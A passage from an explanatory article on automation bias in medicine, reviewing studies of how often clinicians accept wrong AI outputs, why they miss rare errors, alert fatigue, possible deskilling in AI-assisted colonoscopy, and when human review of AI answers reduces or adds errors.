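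To separate the two explanations, researchers could add two groups, one given the flawed text and the other the sound text, both presented as a senior colleague's opinion. If the flawed text lowered scores by 14 points whether physicians thought it came from ChatGPT or a colleague, the AI label would have made no difference, and Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it lowered them by 14 points under ChatGPT's name but only 8 under the colleague's, the other 6 would be automation bias in the strict sense. Estimating that difference as precisely as the original trial estimated its gap would take about 176 physicians, in four groups of 44.

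A group with no advice at all would answer a more practical question, whether flawed advice leaves physicians worse off than none.

The objection seems right about what the trial establishes, and it affects which safeguards to choose. If doctors tend to believe any confident written opinion, a warning specifically about AI would not address the cause.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists' second readings after a first reading by either AI or another person. Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI, and their odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high. This suggests that radiologists are, if anything, more sceptical of AI than of each other.

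However, the AI and the human first readers did not make the same mistakes. Software may make errors that people easily spot, while a second radiologist may miss the same faint tumour as the first. The second readers also dismissed a few correct warnings from the AI. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

### Physicians who trusted a label over the results

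In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the chance to discover from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants who said they worked as doctors. Each participant decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients in turn, all with an invented disease, and immediately saw whether each patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity.

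The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 26 to 41 percentage points for that difference.

The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both types of patient, but on average they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients, whom the AI favoured, and 51 for the others.

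In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the low-sensitivity patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. In the low-sensitivity group, a typical physician would have seen about 8 of roughly 11 treated patients recover, and about 13 of roughly 19 untreated patients. The physicians therefore had the information they needed to doubt the drug, although they had to keep track of it across 60 patients.

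Following the labels may have been reasonable. Doctors seldom have good grounds to reject an established test after a few dozen patients, and Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed that someone had validated the system. They also didn't know the disease or the patient's history, as they would in a real clinic. Their ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen how patients fared with and without the drug.

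Neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels or who believed a person had assigned them. But Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments with members of the public, who were not told that the labels came from AI. This fits the view of Zwaan and colleagues that people can fail to question wrong information from any source. In the first physician experiment, participants' attitudes to AI also had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

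Another simulated study, also with 223 participants, did have a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered healthcare professionals' diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline.

### What "45.5% of errors" means in the knee MRI study

Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 knee MRI cases for a torn anterior cruciate ligament twice, once with AI and once without, with a two-week break between readings. The researchers randomly assigned who would start with the AI. They did not plant any errors in its advice, so all of the AI's wrong diagnoses were real software errors.

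The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, but they still made 290 errors. The researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias, meaning that the AI was wrong and the clinician gave a wrong diagnosis with it after being right without it.

The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' errors, not the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings, or roughly 730. In about 560 of those, the clinician had been right without it. The 132 errors are just under a quarter of these 560, and 1.7% of all the readings.

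The 45.5% also depends on how many other errors remain. In 833 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one when the AI's diagnosis was correct. If the AI had also prevented every remaining error except the 132 attributed to automation bias, that bias would have accounted for 100% of errors, even though the clinicians were no more likely to follow wrong advice.

We also cannot be sure that the AI caused all 132, because people do not always give the same answer when they read a difficult scan twice. In roughly 170 readings, the unaided clinician and the AI were both wrong, yet in about 60 of these the clinician gave the right answer in the AI-assisted round. The same variation presumably turned some right answers into wrong ones.

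A fairer measure counts changes in both directions. On the scans that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right about 77% of the time without it and 67% with it. This drop of about ten points is a better estimate of the harm from wrong advice, but it is uncertain. The AI was wrong on only about 18 of the 200 scans, so a different set of difficult scans could give a noticeably different result.

Experience reduced errors from automation bias but did not eliminate them. Sports medicine specialists made an average of 1.6 such errors each, trainees made 3.1, and orthopaedic clinicians without training in sports medicine made 4.5. The researchers also interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. Asking staff is therefore a poor way for a hospital to find out whether they rely too much on the software.

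### Mammograms, brain scans and ultrasound

An earlier experiment on mammograms found much larger effects. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40. RSNA, the society that published the study, gives the size of each group in its press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

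| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had only five members, and the reported spread implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 57% around its 45.5% accuracy. Its advantage over the other groups is still fairly clear. But these radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

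All three groups also gave the wrong category about one time in five when the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying the suggestions. But the radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so we do not know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. A wrong category may also have little effect on the patient if the next step in her care stays the same. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the experiment as strong on its own terms but warns against applying its percentages to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

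In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. For half of the scans, the system's real output included at least one false alarm.

The three inexperienced radiologists rated places on the scans where the AI had raised a false alarm. When they read the scans without AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm. When they saw the false alarm, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Among the moderately experienced radiologists, certain ratings fell from 18 to 14, which was not a statistically significant change, and among the very experienced they stayed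 at 19. The study therefore only partly replicated the mammography result, because Dratsch and colleagues found an effect at every level of experience.

With three readers in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect on very experienced radiologists. Kim and colleagues also told the readers to look at the AI's markings first, which may have increased its influence. The analysis of bias concerned false alarms, which can lead to errors of commission, so it provides little evidence about errors of omission such as the missed nodule.

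In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and in 76% of its false alarms. The 76% is not exact, because the paper also gives 30% as the share of false alarms that readers did not follow, which would bring the total to 106%. Overall, readers performed much worse without AI, so they might have made some of the same mistakes anyway.

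*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measured automation bias in a breast imaging simulation with residents, who are doctors in specialist training. It scored the BI-RADS category and the management plan separately, and counted automation bias if either matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Scoring only the category would miss a resident who read the image correctly but followed the AI's wrong advice about what to do next.

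In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, a study of brain MRI reports, radiologists changed 128 of 500 diagnoses after getting help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. They corrected 104 and made 24 worse, so harmful changes affected 4.8% of all diagnoses. This is not the rate at which radiologists accepted wrong advice, because it also depends on how often the model was wrong.

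### When clinicians reject wrong advice

In the knee study, clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong. An experiment on sepsis provides more evidence that physicians can improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original treatment decisions overall, but much less reliable in complex cases.

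They then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions with advice from the system. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have chosen the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time.

These physicians did not simply follow the system's recommendations. But the 31.8% was calculated, not measured in a control group, so it cannot show how well they would have done without advice. Even in the better group, physicians failed to choose the best treatment in more than four out of ten decisions.

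Radiologists were also usually right when most of them disagreed with an AI about fractures in children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often radiologists accept errors, because the count leaves out every wrong output that most of them agreed with.

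### What happens in routine care

The only figure from routine care concerns older software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. Presumably, clinicians rejected the wrong diagnosis in the other three-quarters, which is better than most of the imaging experiments suggest. But ECG software differs from modern imaging AI, and clinicians have had decades to learn its weaknesses.

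Evidence from routine care is scarce because hospitals usually don't know which outputs were wrong. In the X-ray case, monthly re-reading would find some missed nodules but wouldn't show whether the label had influenced the radiologist. If the software hid the label until the radiologist had recorded a first opinion, the hospital could compare that opinion with the final report.

Simulations can come closer to real conditions without putting patients at risk. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed physicians in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, an AI system on a display and an experimenter playing the nurse. The setup recreates some of the distractions that an online test leaves out, although participants still know that their mistakes cannot harm a real patient.

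### The range of results

| Study | Clinicians | How the errors arose | Comparison | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Seeded in 3 of 6 cases | Physicians with sound advice | Reasoning score 14 points lower across all six cases |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians in two experiments | Seeded; the labels were meaningless throughout | Patients with the opposite label | Drug use 34 and 42 points higher for the patients the AI favoured |
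| Knee MRI crossover | 40 clinicians | The software's own, in about 9% of readings | Same clinicians without AI | Accuracy fell from about 77% to 67% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Seeded in 12 of 40 mammograms | Mammograms with right suggestions | Wrong category in 55% to 80% of cases, depending on experience |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | The software's own false alarms, in 10 of 20 scans | Same radiologists without AI | Certain "no aneurysm" ratings fell from 19 to 7 of 30 among the inexperienced; no change among the very experienced |
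| *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* | Ultrasound readers | The software's own, in 12% of cases | None for the share followed | Readers followed roughly 70% to 76% of wrong outputs |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 critical care physicians | The system's own advice on six complex decisions | Calculated result of always following it | Best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, against 31.8% |
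| ECG figure in *Black Box Warning* | Clinicians in routine care | The software's own | None | Clinicians accepted about a quarter of wrong diagnoses |

In studies that counted individual decisions, when the AI was wrong, clinicians accepted its output or gave a wrong answer themselves in about a quarter to four-fifths of cases. The lowest rate comes from ECGs in routine care and the highest from inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The middle of this range is not necessarily typical, because the tasks differ and some of the clinicians would have been wrong without the AI.

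Seeded errors are far more frequent than errors in most clinical use, so these percentages also do not measure how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier example, the X-ray software was wrong about five in every 1,000 films it labelled "normal". If radiologists accepted 70% of those wrong labels, they would issue 3.5 wrong reports per 1,000 films. At the error rate in the mammography experiment, the same acceptance rate would produce 210 wrong reports per 1,000.

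Clinicians may accept wrong advice more often when errors are rare. A radiologist who has just seen 200 correct labels has much less reason to doubt the next one than a radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40. But radiologists may also check more carefully when a real patient depends on the result. The experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice in practice.

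## Why do people miss the errors of automated systems?

Research on this question began in aviation and process control, where computers took over much of the monitoring decades before software was used to read X-rays. It points to several causes, and more than one can affect the same person at once. Some make a wrong output harder to recognise, and others make people less willing to object to it.

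### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

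Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. The aided group still gave more correct responses overall (89 out of 100, against 84), because it did better on the events the aid handled correctly.

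The 3% miss rate makes unaided monitoring look better than it was, because Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing. On the 88 ordinary events, the unaided students responded correctly only 82% of the time. The same scoring rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between them.

Students who used the aid guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain the result. An accurate figure in a manual would probably not have made them more careful.

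Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Like the clinicians in the knee MRI study who denied that the AI had misled them, they did not describe their own behaviour accurately.

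### Where attention goes

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend largely on attention. They found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

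On one account, people shift their attention from whatever the automation handles to everything else. Because the automation is usually right, this rarely causes harm, and the habit grows stronger. A radiologist who glances at films labelled "normal" and spends the time saved on difficult scans will usually have made a good choice, but may miss a nodule on one of the few films that were labelled wrongly.

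Later experiments in simulated process control identified three ways people come to follow a wrong instruction. Some don't check all the information that would reveal the error. Others see the contradiction but discount it. Still others look directly at the contradictory information without taking it in. With the X-ray, a radiologist might skip the area behind the heart, notice a spot there but dismiss it as a blood vessel, or look at the spot without registering it. More time might help with the first problem, but it would do less for a radiologist who has already dismissed the spot.

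Trained professionals make errors of both omission and commission, and the clinical experiments found the same tendency with modern AI. The earlier percentages have not carried over, because they vary greatly between tasks. Competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation, since the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues had only mammograms to rate and still gave many wrong answers when the suggestion was wrong. Aviation Today also lists social explanations, such as deference to the computer as an authority, but deference does not fit well with the students' low opinion of their aid.

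### Ability and threshold

A radiologist may accept a wrong label because it looks right, or because it looks doubtful but not doubtful enough to justify an objection. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates these two possibilities. It uses two rates:

- The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer objects to.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer objects to.

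Suppose each film gives the radiologist an impression of how likely the label is to be wrong, which can be expressed as a number. These numbers average 0 for correct labels and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two averages, written *d′*, measures how well the radiologist can tell wrong labels from correct ones. The radiologist objects whenever the number exceeds a threshold.

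In the earlier example, the software labelled 1,000 films "normal" and was wrong about five. With ability fixed at 2, moving the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong labels caught, of 5 | Correct labels questioned, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 4.2 | 158 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.5 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 1.5 | 6 |

The radiologist in the bottom row misses more than four times as many nodules as the one in the top row but is no worse at recognising them, so training in what nodules look like would not address the difference. Greater ability would help, however, because with an ability of 3 and a threshold of 2, the radiologist would catch 84% of the wrong labels and still question only 23 correct ones.

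A hospital therefore needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to know what is going wrong. It can estimate ability as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A rise in overrides alone is weak evidence of better ability. In the breast-screening comparison, for example, the second readers were more willing to overturn the AI, but this may partly reflect a lower threshold for doing so, since they also dismissed a few correct warnings.

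The model assumes that the radiologist has looked at the film. A radiologist who signs without looking has an ability close to zero, and changing the threshold can't make up for that.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The best threshold depends on how often the software is wrong. In the example, it is 1 + ½ ln(*R*/*k*), where *R* is the number of correct labels for every wrong one and *k* is the number of needless objections that would be as bad as one missed error. A radiologist might consider a missed nodule ten times as bad as a needless objection (*k* = 10). If half the labels were wrong, the best threshold would be about −0.15, and the radiologist would catch 98% of the errors. If only five in 1,000 were wrong, it would be about 2.5, and the radiologist would catch 31%.

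Some of this caution is rational, since most objections to a very reliable system are mistaken. But the right threshold also depends on the consequences of an objection. If an objection only leads to a one-minute second look, missing a cancer may well be 200 times as bad as a needless second look. The radiologist should then use a threshold of about 1 and accept 158 needless second looks.

Experiments confirm that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Later work from the same laboratory found that rarity mainly changed people's threshold for reporting a target and had less effect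 on their ability to detect one.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among breast radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity might not account for the whole difference, because the study used only 50 cancers and people may concentrate harder in a test than in routine work.

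These experiments measured how often people missed rare objects and cancers, not rare software errors. It is still reasonable to apply the results to oversight, because a nodule on a film that the software has labelled "normal" is even rarer. NASA slides describe a related trade-off, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

The rarity of errors also distorts what overseers learn from experience. A radiologist who checks 40 films a day that the software has labelled "normal" would meet a wrong label about once every five working days. If the radiologist catches half of these errors and never hears about the rest, the software will seem to make an error only about once every ten working days, half as often as it does.

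A more accurate system can leave fewer uncaught errors even if people catch a smaller share of them. If software improves from 50 wrong labels per 1,000 to five, while the share the radiologist catches falls from 80% to 50%, the number missed drops from ten to 2.5.

### Time pressure

A radiologist who looks only briefly gathers less evidence. In a simple model where information builds up evenly, the ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones grows with the square root of viewing time, so cutting one minute to fifteen seconds would halve that ability. A radiologist whose ability fell from 2 to 1 and who still questioned 2.3% of correct labels would catch 16% of the wrong ones, down from 50%.

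Real reading is less regular than in this model. An experienced radiologist sees a lot in the first few seconds but may need a deliberate second look to find a nodule behind the heart. The model therefore probably overstates the loss for obvious nodules and may understate it for hidden ones.

Time pressure can also raise the threshold for following up. For example, a radiologist with 60 films left to read may notice a doubtful spot but decide it isn't worth a phone call.

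### Anchoring on the label

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgement to shift towards the first answer they see. A radiologist who reads "normal" before looking at the film starts from that answer and needs a reason to reject it. Even without time pressure, the radiologist can miss a nodule that they would have recognised on an unlabelled film.

It is hard to say how much anchoring contributes to missed errors. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the AI's markings first, but had no group that saw them last. To isolate the effect, a study would have to show the same wrong output to some radiologists before they form an opinion and to others afterwards.

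Merely expecting help may also make people search less effectively. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. This effect would be a problem for a display that hides the label until the radiologist records a first opinion, because the radiologist would still expect the label.

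### Losing an independent check

A second opinion is most useful when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the software and the radiologist each miss ten nodules in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about one in 100. But if the radiologist examines only the places the software marks, all ten nodules the software missed will go undetected, however skilled the radiologist is.

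Some evidence suggests that AI can narrow a doctor's search in this way. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, when AI was marking possible polyps. This is what one would expect if the doctors were waiting for the marks, though they might instead have been searching more efficiently.

The students in Skitka's study made errors even though they had an independent check that was always right. Radiologists have no check that dependable. The original film is the same evidence that the software used, and earlier films and the patient's history help only if the radiologist has time to look at them.

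### Alert fatigue

When a system gives too many false alarms, people start to ignore the true ones as well. The classic case in medicine is drug alerts, which warn prescribing doctors about allergies, doses or interactions. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

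Those figures do not mean that clinicians were wrong that often. Suppose ten of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a system flags nine of them along with 10% of the safe ones. It produces 108 alerts, of which 99 are false. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 92% of the time, which makes the habit hard to break, but would still let through the nine dangerous prescriptions that the system flagged.

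Alert fatigue is in one sense the opposite of automation bias, because the clinician rejects the output too readily. But inattention can cause both. A doctor may dismiss a correct drug interaction warning and then accept a wrong dose suggestion on the next screen without properly examining either.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that some doctors using AI during colonoscopy found its sound signal especially disturbing, and that false markings could be exhausting. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the interruptions but also remove some correct warnings.

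### Do clinicians lose skill?

The causes described so far apply while the software is running. Regular use might also weaken users' own skills, as Gitau fears, which would leave patients less protected whenever the software is off.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

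The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The biggest objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors were hurrying. They also did not know why more than a third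 of the patients had come for the examination, and a different mix of patients could change how many adenomas there were to find.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be because unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there was no sign that they were missing more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. Either the AI made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

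In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors may have shifted their skill to other tasks. If AI reliably marks polyps, a doctor may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing every part of the bowel wall. That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether anything else improved. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the result as an early signal.

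Later studies have not found the same decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. But ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

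Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between 31.9% and 36.3% was not significant once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the final period, so this group's result is less certain.

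For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish one, at 0.69, would fall outside that range. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the doctors in Okumura's study also worked with and without AI during the same period, and their unaided detection did not fall. Alternatively, any loss may mainly affect small polyps, which the Norwegian study did not count.

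The evidence therefore does not show that AI generally makes experienced clinicians less skilled, though a short-term effect remains possible. The effect on trainees is less clear, because they might never develop the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped these doctors while they used it. It recommends that future research prioritise how well they perform without AI after training with it.

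### Which causes can anyone change?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) divides the design of oversight into technical features, the people who do the work, and their working conditions. The manufacturer controls most of the technical features, and the hospital controls most of the rest.

| Cause | What the manufacturer can change | What the hospital can change | What neither can remove |
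|---|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | How easily the radiologist can check an output | Interruptions and competing tasks | Limits on human attention |
| High threshold for objecting | How much effort an objection takes | How managers respond to objections | The trade-off between missed errors and needless objections |
| Rarity | Very little, since better software makes errors rarer | How many errors staff meet in practice sessions | The rarity of errors in real work |
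| Time pressure | How long each check takes | Films per hour | Emergencies |
| Anchoring | When the label appears | Whether staff form an opinion first | The knowledge that software will also check |
| Loss of independent information | Whether marks steer the search | Access to earlier films and records | Reliance on the same original film |
| Alert fatigue | How readily the system gives an alert | Which optional alerts are active | Some false alarms, if the system is to catch rare dangers |
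| Loss of skill | Very little | Regular work without the software | Some forgetting of skills that people seldom use |

The rarity of errors is the hardest of these causes to remove because it results from accurate software, which everyone wants. A manufacturer should not make its software worse to keep radiologists alert, and a hospital cannot put deliberate errors into real patients' reports. Even a rested radiologist with plenty of time will come across few wrong labels, and some of the nodules that the software mislabels will be almost impossible to see.

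## Do a clinician and an AI together do better than either alone?

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone. One reason is that overseers who catch some of an AI's errors also overturn some of its correct outputs, and a more accurate AI has more correct outputs to overturn.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a torn ligament, and a clinician reviews every answer. Three rates determine how many answers are wrong afterwards:

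- *e*, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong;
- *h*, the share of those wrong outputs that the clinician corrects;
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that the clinician overturns.

If every objection changes the answer, *h* and *f* are the hit and false-alarm rates from signal detection theory. The error rate after review is then *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The first term is the share of all answers that the clinician leaves wrong. The second is the share that the clinician makes wrong, since overturning a correct answer to a yes-or-no question always produces an incorrect one.

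A clinician who corrects most of an AI's errors can still increase the total number of errors by overturning correct outputs. For example, an AI might be wrong 2% of the time, and the clinician might correct 60% of its errors but overturn 5% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong. The clinician corrects 12 of these and leaves 8, but also overturns 49 of the 980 correct ones, so errors rise from 20 to 57.

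Review reduces errors only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce, so *eh* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, *h*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the clinician has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. A clinician who corrects 60% of the errors would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the correct outputs.

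The same clinician would help a lot with a weaker AI. If the AI were wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases, the clinician would leave 80 of its 200 errors uncorrected and add 40, reducing the total to 120. The clinician would correct as many errors as they add if the AI were wrong about 7.7% of the time.

The formula counts every error equally, which is often unrealistic in medicine. In the earlier X-ray example, a radiologist caught half of the five wrong "normal" labels and questioned 23 correct ones. If each needless question led to an unnecessary scan, the number of errors would rise from 5 to about 25. If a missed nodule were ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the total harm would fall only from 50 units to 48. But if questioning a label led only to a one-minute second look, the review would clearly be worthwhile.

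*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives similar conditions and counts decisions in seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table applies the formula to two of these datasets, to the invented examples, and to the earlier knee MRI study of 40 clinicians.

| Case | AI errors per 1,000 | Errors corrected (*h*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Errors per 1,000 after review |
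|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, accurate AI | 20 | 60% | 5% | 57 |
| Invented, weaker AI | 200 | 60% | 5% | 120 |
| Knee MRI, Campagner and colleagues | 198 | 66% | 20% | 227 |
| Bowel endoscopy, Campagner and colleagues | 271 | 42% | 5.5% | 198 |
| Knee MRI, 40 clinicians | about 91 | about 67% | about 0.7% | 36 |

Clinicians in the two knee studies corrected about the same share of the AI's errors, but their review made the results worse in one study and much better in the other. This was because they overturned correct outputs more often in the study where review made the results worse. The endoscopists corrected a smaller share of errors than either group, but their review still improved the results.

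The clinician and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI may discourage people from correcting it, but by their own counts, clinicians in those four datasets more often relied on the AI too little than too much. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice roughly six to eleven times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Having to record their own diagnosis first may have made them reluctant to change it, and all four studies used a simulated AI.

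Overrides can be counted in routine care, but it is hard to tell whether they were correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the use of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of its positive results, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have been checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

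### What hundreds of experiments found

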